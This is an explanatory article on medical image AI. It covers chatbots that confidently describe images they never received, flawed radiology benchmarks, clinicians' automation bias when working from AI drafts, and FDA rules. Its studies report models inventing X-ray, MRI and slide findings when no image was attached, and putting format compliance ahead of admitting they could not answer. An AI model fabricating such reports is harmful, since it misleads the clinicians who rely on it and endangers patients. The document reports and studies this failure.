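The Stanford researchers wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, from brain MRI to car number plates. They sent the questions as plain text through the companies' developer interfaces, with no other instructions. GPT-5 checked whether each answer mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of answers that did neither.

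GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models confidently described the missing images over 60% of the time on average. That average includes paintings, circuits and crowds, so it is not a rate for medical images. Most of the rates rose to between 90% and 100% when the researchers added an instruction to rely on the visual evidence. This instruction is common in tests of these models, and it implies that an image is there.

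The invented descriptions are detailed. GPT-5 wrote a full report on a missing chest X-ray and concluded that there was no acute abnormality. Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke on the left side of the brain from a missing MRI. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The chatbots' ordinary websites and apps detected missing images more often than the developer interfaces did. But adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message brought the mirages back.

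### Which diseases the model invents

In a separate test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe an image and give a final diagnosis. They did this for a mole, an ECG, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, repeating each request 200 times with a different random seed. Every prompt stated that one image was attached.

The most common answers included "normal" and no diagnosis, which includes responses reporting that the image was missing. But for all five image types, diseases together outnumbered these answers. Melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours were among the most frequent diseases.

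As in the Aachen study, the request for a diagnosis may have caused some of this. Published medical images also show disease far more often than healthy tissue, so a model trained on them may well be biased towards reporting disease. The test covered only one model. An invented melanoma would at least send the patient to a doctor, who would look at the skin. An invented normal X-ray, like GPT-5's, could be more dangerous because it might go unchecked.

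### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues also gave four chatbots the questions from six standard benchmarks, with and without the images:

mirage score = accuracy without the image ÷ accuracy with the image

One of the benchmarks, MicroVQA, has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. The last row of the table subtracts 20 points from both accuracies before dividing, because a random guess among five options is right 20% of the time.

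| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Right without images | 456 (43.8%) | 335 (32.1%) |
| Accuracy with images | 61.5% | 68.8% |
| Mirage score | 71% | 47% |
| Mirage score, allowing for guesses | 57% | 25% |

The chatbots' average scores were 70% to 80%. The benchmarks' averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks near the top. NDTV's *AI May Be Guessing X-Ray Results, Not Reading Them* reported the 70% to 80% as accuracy, but each score is a ratio of two accuracies. GPT-5.1 answered fewer than half of the MicroVQA questions correctly without the images.

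Random guessing can also produce a high mirage score. VQA-RAD, the radiology benchmark, consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that gets 70% of them right with the images and about 50% without them, by guessing, has a mirage score of 71%, although it has learned nothing from the text.

Asadi and colleagues write that, on every benchmark, each chatbot's accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy it gained from seeing them. Their counts for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA contradict this, unless the counts come from a different run. The model scored 32.1% without images, and the images added 36.7 points. On the three benchmarks with published counts, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of three chatbots with images and the least accurate without them, as one would hope of a model that uses the image.

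The prompts for MicroVQA and several other benchmarks said that there was an image and required the model to choose an answer. The score therefore measures how much a model can get right from the text, not whether it would decline to answer if allowed. The prompts also named the benchmark, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images. This suggests that the model had learned the benchmark's patterns, or some of its questions, during training.

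### A text-only model beats the radiologists

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Stanford researchers fine-tuned a small version of Qwen2.5, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot accept images, on 100,000 of the benchmark's training questions and answers. On the held-out test questions, it beat all the leading chatbots tested and outscored the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote plausible explanations of what the X-rays showed.

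This model must have relied entirely on the text. For example, a question that asks which other finding accompanies the patient's enlarged heart reveals that the heart is enlarged, which makes fluid around the lungs a good guess. Other clues are harder for a person to notice, such as correct options that tend to be slightly more specific than the others. Asadi and colleagues think some of these patterns come from language models that help to write benchmark questions.

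The contest was uneven, because the small model had trained on 100,000 questions in the same style and the radiologists presumably had not. But the result still shows that a high score on ReXVQA is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, responded that "something is deeply wrong", which is true of the benchmark. But his *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models* blames the leading models, and a text-only model's success can't show how well they see.

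### Why telling a model to guess lowered its score

The researchers then told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23, better in five and the same in two.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model warned that it is guessing uses only obvious clues, such as which disease is most common. In their account, a model that answers as if it had an image invents one to fit the question, and may then draw on patterns that it would not use in an open guess. They infer this from the scores and have not shown the mechanism. The warning may simply have made GPT-5.1 more cautious, and they tested only one wording on one model.

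The result still matters to people who build benchmarks, who often ask a model to guess without the images and delete the questions it gets right. If being asked to guess lowers the model's score, this check leaves in questions that the model could have answered from the text alone.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism behind mirages inside two open general-purpose models. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same one with and without the image. On radiology questions, a simple classifier using the models' internal activity could identify these answers 72% to 75% of the time, against 50% by chance. They propose that some mirages come straight from clues in the text, while in others the model builds a false image internally. If so, removing the clues from a benchmark would prevent only the text-based mirages. However,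 their label also includes cases where the model read the image properly but would have guessed the same answer without it. They leave the causal test to later work.

### What B-Clean removes

B-Clean, the Stanford team's remedy, tests every model on a benchmark without the images and deletes each question that any model got right. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images. The team applied B-Clean to three benchmarks and three chatbots.

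| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, % before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro, % before and after | Gemini 3 Pro, % before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5, 15.4 | 63.5, 22.1 | 68.8, 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5, 41.1 | 65.9, 39.1 | 77.8, 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0, 67.1 | 68.0, 68.2 | 81.0, 72.8 |

B-Clean removed about three-quarters of the questions, but the text may have given away fewer answers than that, because models can also guess correctly. If three models guess at random among five options, at least one of them will be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, so B-Clean would delete about half of even a benchmark whose text gave no clues.

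The questions that remain are also unusually hard. B-Clean keeps only those that every model got wrong when given the text alone, so a model that falls back on its text-only guess will now do worse than chance. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, where random guessing should score 20%. Asadi and colleagues say the new scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part, and the ranking of those models changed little. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two. Those two finished about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro.

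### Removing images from medical journal questions

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu and colleagues scored chatbots' X-ray reports and also ran similar experiments on questions from two medical journals, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Clinicians picked out 175 NEJM questions that nobody should be able to answer without the image. Many of these consist only of "What is the diagnosis?" and five options. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

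| Model | JAMA, with and without image | NEJM, with and without image | Image-required, with and without image | Image-required, no image, options shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6, 82.9 | 80.9, 67.6 | 66.3, 37.7 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8, 74.9 | 80.0, 65.0 | 67.4, 37.1 | 33.1 |
| o3 | 84.8, 82.7 | 80.9, 67.0 | 61.7, 37.7 | 31.4 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9, 68.9 | 66.9, 37.3 | 46.3, 3.4 | 0.6 |

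The JAMA results are weak evidence against the models, because the questions include the patient's history and the clinicians judged most of them answerable from the text. Doctors also often diagnose from the history. The 175 questions that require the image are more revealing, because GPT-5 got 37.7% of them right without it, nearly twice what guessing would give.

Memorisation may explain part of that, since the journal's questions are online. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with answers from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20.0%, the rate expected from random guessing. The model had apparently relied on the original set of options, perhaps because they had appeared together in its training data.

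Shuffling the answer options gives weaker evidence. After the shuffle, GPT-5 got ten fewer questions right without the images and eight more right with them. Gu and colleagues treat the loss as a sign that the model relies on the order of the options, and suggest that the gain may be partly chance. The two changes are about the same size, so chance could account for much of both, although o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did worse without the images and better with them.

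GPT-4o came last without the image, scoring 3.4%, because it often declined to answer. Declining was the right response, but a benchmark that counts only correct answers rewards a model for inventing a diagnosis rather than asking for the missing image. GPT-4o did answer the JAMA questions, where it could use the history, and got 68.9% of them right.

### Whether models ignore an image they have

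These experiments do not show that a chatbot ignores an image it has received, and Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim this. Two of Gu and colleagues' results are evidence against it. On identically worded questions with four irrelevant options, GPT-5 scored 20.0% without the image and 90.9% with it, so the image made the difference.

The researchers also replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. A model that ignored the image would have repeated its original answers and could have scored at most about 17% on the new ones. GPT-5 evidently used the new image in many cases, though far from all. The replacements came from a Google image search and may have been harder to read than the originals.

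Any one answer could still come from the text. The open models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested, for example, often kept their old answers after a similar swap. A doctor reading a single description cannot tell whether it came from the image or the text.

### Specialised models without the image

Asadi and colleagues tested mainly commercial chatbots. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) used 400 questions from four medical benchmarks to compare three open medical models with Qwen2.5-VL, the general-purpose model all three are based on.

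| Model | Real image, % correct | Plain grey image, % correct | No image, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.5 | 43.5 | 34.5 |
| MedVLThinker, trained on medical text | 56.3 | 44.8 | 47.0 |
| MedVLThinker, trained on medical images | 58.8 | 46.3 | 54.8 |
| CORAL | 63.3 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

MedVLThinker, which is Qwen2.5-VL with further training on medical images, scored 2.3 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL when given the real image, a difference that could be chance, and 20.3 points higher when given no image. MedVLThinker seems to have learned to answer without the image, much as the pathology model Patho-R1 did. But when both models received a plain grey image, the gap was under three points. Qwen2.5-VL may have scored so low with no image partly because it declined to answer.

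Zafar and colleagues trained CORAL by rewarding it for changing its answer when they replaced the image with a similar one that had a different correct answer. It was the most accurate model with real images, but it got half the questions right without any image. Its training and test questions came partly from the same benchmarks.

Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, made images progressively noisier or blurrier until they were black, and let the model answer "I don't know". Once MedGemma's confident correct answers were no more common than a fixed guess would achieve, it still gave an answer other than "I don't know" in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the images and the type of damage. They call this a mirage too, but the model still had a degraded image and some of its answers were right, so the figures are not comparable with Stanford's. By contrast, Ovis, a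 general-purpose open model, declined to answer 98.6% of the radiology questions even when the images were clear.

For written reports, researchers can compare a model with a template that describes the same normal scan for every patient. According to *RadMatch* (2026), most models that write CT reports leave a greater number of significant errors than such a template. The template misses every disease, so whatever disease these models detected did not make up for their other errors. None of these studies includes a missing-image result for a commercial specialised product such as AIRead or Harrison.Rad.

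### Broken uploads and newer models

The mirage effect is most dangerous when an upload fails. If a hospital's software asks a chatbot for a chest X-ray report but fails to send the image, the chatbot may return a normal report, and nothing in the text would show that it had no X-ray. The software can prevent this by confirming that the file is there before it asks for a report, but that check would not catch a blank image or another patient's X-ray.

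Newer models do not necessarily handle a missing image better. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that used questions about charts, with the charts removed. GPT-5.1 attempted an answer about 34% of the time. Its successor, GPT-5.2, did so 88.8% of the time when the prompt required a strict format, such as a single whole number, and 54% when the format was looser. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 put following the format ahead of admitting that it couldn't answer. A hospital system that requires every field of a report form to be filled in could have the same effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a related weakness in health conversations, where GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for information that might be missing.

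The companies have since released GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5, which none of these experiments included. GPT-5.2's result is a good reason to repeat the experiments on the new models rather than assume that the problem has gone.

A second program can check the answer before anyone sees it. In one example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), an open model, InternVL3, received an unrelated image and a question about where a large mass on a scan began. It answered that the mass began in the pituitary gland, and gave the same answer for a blank image. The checker detected that the image was unrelated and replaced the answer with a statement that the model could not answer. Withholding the 30% of answers with the lowest checker confidence removed more than half of the remaining mirages, but some of the withheld answers would have been sound.

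Developers can also train models to decline when an image is wrong or missing. Ordinary training pairs each question with its correct image, so a model never learns what to do in these cases. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) adds them to training. Across ten open models, this training cut the mirage rate on blank or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18%. The models stopped describing blank images, but they also declined some valid ones. The remaining mirages came from wrong images of the expected type, such as another patient's chest X-ray. A busy clinic is also least likely to notice this kind of mix-up.

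## Studies of clinicians working from AI drafts

The doctor who signs the report is usually the last person who can catch a model's mistake, such as describing the wrong patient's X-ray or calling a normal heart enlarged. But people who work with a machine that is usually right tend to accept its suggestions without checking them properly, a habit called automation bias. A doctor working from a draft report may therefore leave in a false sentence or fail to look for anything the draft does not mention.

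Checking a draft is also a different task from reading an image. Radiologists working without a draft typically go through the image in a set order and write down what stands out, but with a draft they may instead go sentence by sentence, checking each one against the image. They could then glance at a heart of normal size and accept the word "enlarged", even if they would never have used it themselves.

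### How many errors the checker has to catch

As a model improves, its mistakes become rarer, and doctors can easily stop looking for them. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues) describes MAIRA-X, a specialised research model trained on 3.1 million studies from the Mayo Clinic. In a blind review of reports on 600 X-rays, nine radiologists found critical errors in 4.6% of the model's reports and 3.0% of the original reports. A doctor working from such drafts would meet a critical error in about one report in 22.

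The check does not have to be perfect to match unaided reading. If editing adds no new errors, the share of the draft's serious errors that the doctor must correct is:

share to correct = 1 − (radiologists' own error rate ÷ draft's error rate)

With MAIRA-X, a radiologist would need to catch 35% of the drafts' critical errors (1 − 3.0/4.6) to sign no more of them than the original reports contained. At the rates of RADPEER 3b (the grade for an unacceptable miss that matters clinically) in the Korean emergency department, the share would be 17% for MedGemma and 68% for Lingshu, the weaker model. These figures show only how many errors doctors would need to catch, and measuring how many they actually catch requires giving them wrong advice.

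### Persuasive explanations of wrong diagnoses

Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital did this in a study published in *Radiology* in August 2026. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-ray, CT, MRI or PET. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, the cases came from a weekly series run by the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology. The readers first worked alone. In a second session they also saw a suggested diagnosis and a written rationale from one of two chatbot set-ups:

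- **High accuracy:** GPT-5 received the clinical details and a radiologist's written description of the images. It was right in 76% of cases.
- **Low accuracy:** GPT-4o received the clinical details and the images themselves. It was right in 27%.

Accuracy was 27% when a chatbot had to interpret the images and 76% when a different model was given written descriptions instead. AuntMinnie credits the descriptions with the improvement, but the change of model may account for part of it.

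The researchers measured what made readers more or less likely to go wrong.

| Factor | Effect measured | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Better rationale | Rejecting a correct suggestion | 0.79 |
| Better rationale | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 1.71 |
| More expert reader | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.54 |
| More confident reader | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.80 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio is the number by which the odds are multiplied. If readers accept 40% of wrong suggestions, the odds of acceptance are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.71 raises those odds to 1.14, which corresponds to accepting 53%. The odds ratio for expertise would lower the share accepted from 40% to 26%.

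A better rationale also helped readers accept correct advice, but the effect was smaller. If readers reject 20% of correct suggestions, an odds ratio of 0.79 lowers that to about 16%. With these invented starting rates, a better rationale adds 13 mistakes for every 100 wrong suggestions and prevents about four for every 100 correct ones. It would reduce mistakes overall only if the model were right more than about 79% of the time. This calculation somewhat overstates the harm, because a reader who rejects a wrong suggestion may still choose another wrong diagnosis.

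Two of the cases show how the chatbot's suggestions could mislead readers or help them. A 50-year-old woman had a chest wall mass that was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura (the lining of the lung). The chatbot wrongly suggested a different tumour, synovial sarcoma, with a rationale that scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis. In a 61-year-old man with diabetes, the chatbot correctly suggested mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection, with a rationale that scored 5 out of 5. Three of the five readers were wrong before they saw the suggestion, and all five were right afterwards.

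The chatbot's stated confidence was a more useful guide. Successful collaboration was more likely when that confidence was high (odds ratio 3.82) and when the reader was an expert (2.06), although experts paid less attention to the chatbot's confidence. The study had only ten readers and used teaching cases, which tend to be harder than routine work. Its finding about expertise is still a reason to be cautious about giving chatbots to junior doctors, who may gain most from correct advice but be least able to reject incorrect advice.

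### Following GPT-4 when it is wrong

A larger experiment suggests that the format of the advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz, using a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's answer, based on the same text and images, either as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses, or with step-by-step reasoning.

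| Advice from GPT-4 | GPT-4 right, % | Radiologists' gain over no help, points | Followed GPT-4 when right, % | Followed GPT-4 when wrong, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75 | 5.0 | 81 to 90 | 25 to 31 |
| List of five | 65 (first on the list) | 2.5 | 75 to 88 | 63 to 80 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80 | 12.2 | 91 to 94 | 30 |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was itself correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was too large to attribute easily to chance.

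Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not with the bare diagnosis. Radiologists followed about 30% of wrong answers that came with reasoning and about 28% of those that came with little or none. The reasoning helped by leading them to follow more of the correct answers.

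Some of the gain also came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the model was either right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy was then 94.0% with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list, so the reasoning no longer had an advantage. The radiologists described as having "followed" GPT-4 also include everyone whose diagnosis matched the model's, and some of them would have made the same mistake alone.

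Doctors shown the list did worst when its first entry was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop considering others. MedGemma's reports in the Korean study contained long lists of this kind, which could have the same effect on doctors editing the reports.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so even the best group overruled its right answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones. That may not happen in ordinary practice, where the doctor has the full scan and the patient's records. GPT-4 may also have seen the quiz cases in training, because they are public, although a test found little sign that it had memorised them.

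Marks on an image can also mislead. In *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI*, Prinster and Mahmood (2024) gave 220 physicians correct or incorrect AI advice on chest X-rays, varying the type of explanation and the AI's confidence. Physicians may rely too much on AI when it points to a specific area of the X-ray, according to RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*. A box around a nodule may make a false finding more convincing, even though it also shows the doctor where to check.

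### Chatbots that work from the doctor's own description

Few studies have examined clinicians using general-purpose chatbots to interpret images. Spitzer and colleagues did so, as did Song and colleagues in their low-accuracy set-up, but in both studies the chatbot suggested diagnoses rather than drafting reports for doctors to edit.

Some studies that seem to cover this use gave the chatbot only text, not images. AuntMinnie describes one in which 12 readers interpreted 40 brain MRI scans. Four were neuroradiologists, four radiology residents, and four neurology or neurosurgery residents with no formal radiology training. Each wrote down the findings and three possible diagnoses, then revised the diagnoses after seeing what GPT-4.1 suggested from the written findings. The chatbot's accuracy closely followed the quality of the reader's description. It could suggest a rare disease that fitted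 the findings, but it could not point out a lesion the reader had overlooked.

Readers may also be unable to check a chatbot's sources. *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis* tested a chatbot that searches the internet and cites what it finds. The paper classed 5.4% of the responses as hallucinatory, meaning factually wrong or misleading. The chatbot cited an average of 13 sources per case, more than a busy doctor could realistically open. Using the chatbot may have improved readers' accuracy compared with an ordinary internet search, but it had no clear effect on their reading time or confidence.

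### Drafts in a working hospital

Research on drafting concerns specialised models. The most informative study ran at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals around Chicago, from November 2023 to April 2024. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that the hospitals had trained on their own records. It drafted reports on X-rays of any part of the body, using the reason for the examination and one earlier imaging study if available. The draft was ready within seconds, and the radiologist could open it as a template in the usual reporting software, edit it and sign.

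The researchers compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using AI drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported earlier without them. The average time per report fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. With the margin of error, the saving could be anywhere from 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists who did not use the drafts were no faster in the later period, so a general speed-up across the hospitals is unlikely to explain the difference. But the drafts were not assigned at random, and radiologists may have opened them more often for simpler X-rays.

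The radiologists changed, added or deleted about 31 words for every 100 in a typical chest X-ray draft, and 63 for every 100 in drafts for other parts of the body. These counts include changes of style, so they do not show how many errors the radiologists corrected.

Other radiologists then graded 800 of the finished reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts. They found no significant difference between the two groups in clinical accuracy, or in how often reports left something out or included something extra. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the reports written from AI drafts and 16 of the others.

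This is good evidence that the drafts did not cause a large drop in quality, but weaker evidence about rare, serious errors. If working from drafts raised the share of reports with a critical error from 3.0% (the rate in the original reports) to 4.6% (the rate in MAIRA-X's), a study would need about 2,200 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. This one had 400. The number of later corrections is a poor substitute because it leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

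A doctor's edits do not always make an AI draft as good as a report written from scratch. In the study by Tanno and colleagues, radiologists preferred human reports to edited AI reports on MIMIC-CXR, but not on a private collection, as Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues note. Part of that preference may reflect local writing habits rather than errors.

### Where the time is saved

Some tools suggest parts of a report instead of writing a full draft. In *Enhancing Radiology Workflows Through Collaborative AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists reported 50 chest X-rays twice, once with a specialised model that suggested text as they wrote. They could accept, change or reject each suggestion. Average writing time fell by 7.8%, which could be due to chance, but by 18.3% for complex reports.

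The radiologists who accepted the most suggestions saved the most time, up to 27.2%. This could mean that the suggestions were good or that the radiologists had stopped checking them, so researchers need to measure errors as well as time. Pellegrini and colleagues found no loss of quality, but they measured it with automatic scores, which can miss a reversed finding. Distinguishing efficient editing from careless acceptance would require a much larger study.

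Evidence on CT drafts is similarly limited. In what they believe is the first study of AI-assisted drafting for CT, Fahrner and Rajpurkar (2025) had seven radiologists each read 50 scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Their system checks for 63 specific findings, then writes text for a structured report. Radiologists would still have to find anything outside that list themselves.

### Aidoc's test on more than 20,000 cases

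The largest study so far comes from Aidoc, the company that makes First Read. Aidoc (2026) describes First Read as software that analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text. On 30 November 2026 the company released what it calls a preliminary study of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports that independent subspecialist radiologists graded finished reports on a scale adapted from RADPEER, without knowing which readers had used First Read.

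| | With First Read, % | Without, % |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray: grader agreed with the report | 96.2 | 93.9 |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| CT: grader agreed with the report | 97.0 | 94.5 |
| CT: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 2.4 | 4.4 |

The company describes these as relative reductions of 31% for chest X-rays and 45% for CT. In absolute terms, First Read was associated with about 15 fewer important discrepancies per 1,000 chest X-rays and 20 fewer per 1,000 CT scans. These improvements are worthwhile if the software caused them.

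Blind grading cannot correct for differences between the two groups of cases. If the more careful radiologists adopted First Read sooner, or if radiologists used it on simpler scans, some of the improvement would have occurred without it. A trial that assigned cases at random would show how much of the improvement came from First Read.

The result also doesn't show how well radiologists catch the draft's mistakes. Suppose that without help they make 44 important errors in 1,000 CT reports. The draft might prevent 30 of them and introduce ten new ones that nobody notices, which would leave 24, the rate in the study. Or it might prevent 20 and introduce none, which would give the same published rate. In the first case, though, ten patients would have been harmed by errors the radiologist would not have made alone.

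The graders may also have shown a form of automation bias. Like the first radiologist, they had a finished report to compare with the image, so they could have missed the same plausible false findings. Researchers could avoid this problem by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many remain in the final reports, but none of the drafting studies described here did so.

### Reading first, and other safeguards

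The simplest proposed safeguard is for the doctor to read the image and record an opinion before seeing the draft. RT Medical recommends this on the basis of Song's study, in which more confident readers accepted fewer wrong suggestions. But every reader in that study worked alone first, so it did not compare reading first with seeing the suggestion first. Reading first may reduce the benefit of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a first idea, but helped very little afterwards. Reading first would also take up much of the time that drafts are meant to save.

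A hospital can instead run the AI as a check on the finished report. Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood (2023), in *Cross-Check QA*, tested this with software that detects urgent findings on CT. A scan went for review if the software had flagged a finding that the radiologist's report did not mention, and the radiologist had never opened the software's result. Of more than 111,000 scans, 46 met these conditions, and 26 of those contained a real finding.

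The method cannot bias the first reading, and it produced few alerts, more than half of them correct. However, it caught only omissions. It would also need changing for use with AI drafts, because a radiologist who has edited a draft has already seen the AI's findings. A different model would have to do the check, preferably one that does not tend to miss the same things.

Software also searched the drafts from Northwestern's model for any unexpected pneumothorax that needed urgent attention, so that it could be flagged before anyone had read the X-ray. The software ran on 97,651 X-rays without alerting doctors and flagged 78, of which 56 were real according to the radiologist's final report. Its flags were ready in a median of 24 seconds, while radiologists notified the ward after a median of 24.5 minutes. One patient with a large pneumothorax had gone home after a preliminary reading missed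 it, and the hospital called them back six hours later.

But the alarm caught only 24 of the 33 cases that met its criteria and led a radiologist to contact the ward. Radiologists described eight of the nine missed cases as small, suspected or uncertain, whereas the drafts reported no significant pneumothorax. A doctor would need to look carefully at the film to correct a draft like that, so the alarm is useful for speed but does not make it safe to trust a negative draft.

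Training can help too. In *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*, radiology residents diagnosed brain MRI cases more accurately with a chatbot after a ten-minute tutorial. They were significantly more accurate with the chatbot than with an ordinary internet search, but only after the tutorial. Nearly all their questions also became specific instructions. That shows they had learned to get better answers, which is a different skill from rejecting a persuasive wrong one.

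Another possibility is to mark the sentences the model is least sure of, so that the doctor checks those first. Song's results are encouraging because the model's confidence was a useful signal to readers. But the marks would help only if most errors were in the marked sentences. If the model were as overconfident as several of those tested on Radiology's Last Exam, the marks could make things worse by drawing the doctor's attention away from mistakes the model was confident about.

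## How regulators treat the two kinds of system, and who must check the output

The maker of a drafting tool may have to show a regulator that the tool is safe and effective before a hospital can buy it. This depends largely on what the maker says the tool is for. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

### The maker's stated purpose

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA can infer that intention from the label, advertising, company statements and the product's design. A disclaimer therefore helps a company, but the FDA can still decide that its software is a medical device. Marketing claims still matter after the FDA's latest changes, according to *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a summary by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory.

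Suppose two companies use the same model, and both versions write "small left pleural effusion" about the same X-ray. One company sells its version to hospitals for drafting reports, which makes it a medical device. The other offers its version as a general assistant that accepts any picture, and tells users not to rely on it for diagnosis. The second version is probably not a medical device, although a wrong description from it could do the same harm.

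### Why analysing an image rules out the exemption

In 2016, Congress exempted some software that helps health professionals make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance reissued on 29 January, explains the four conditions that the software must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal such as an ECG.
2. It works from medical information, such as a laboratory result or a written report.
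3. It gives a health professional recommendations and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Any model a company offers for describing X-rays fails the first condition. The FDA counts measuring a structure, locating a suspected nodule and telling normal from abnormal as analysis. Its definition of a medical image includes pathology slides and skin photographs. It also includes pictures taken for other reasons if software analyses them for a medical purpose, so a program that checks holiday photographs for melanoma would fail too.

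Software that analyses medical images is not exempt from FDA device rules just because a doctor checks its output. In one of the FDA's examples, a program turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a recommended diagnosis, which a professional reviews and finalises. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against this program. If the program also analyses the image to produce the findings, it remains a device that the FDA intends to oversee. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* identifies summarising radiologists' findings as a use that the new guidance could affect.

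The distinction makes some medical sense. In Song's study in Seoul, a chatbot given a radiologist's description of the images was right far more often than an older chatbot given the images themselves.

Programs that work from text can still be regulated, however. The FDA treats a program as a device if it reads the radiologist's report on a suspected stroke and recommends whether to start a particular drug. The agency reasons that doctors making urgent decisions have too little time to review the basis for a recommendation, which increases automation bias.

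The exemption also covers only software for professionals. The American College of Radiology (ACR) notes that online AI services offering to interpret medical images for consumers generally fall under FDA regulation.

### How chatbots stay outside the rules

A general-purpose chatbot does not need the exemption if it has no medical purpose, so regulators treat it very differently from a specialised model.

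| | Specialised product for drafting reports | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Describing medical images for radiologists | Answering questions about any text or picture |
| Likely US status | Medical device | Probably not a device, unless the company promotes it for diagnosis |
| Evidence the FDA needs before sale | Safety and effectiveness for the stated use | None |
| Changes to the model | Limited by the clearance | At the company's discretion |

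Chatbot companies restrict medical use in their terms. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review medical guidance before a business passes it to consumers. Google's 2025 terms for developers using Gemini prohibit clinical use and any use that would need clearance from a device regulator.

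These terms place duties on the customer, but they do not stop a chatbot from describing an uploaded X-ray. A hospital that connects a chatbot to its scanners to draft reports gives the software a medical purpose that the developer disclaimed, and may take on some of a manufacturer's responsibilities.

### Should actual use decide?

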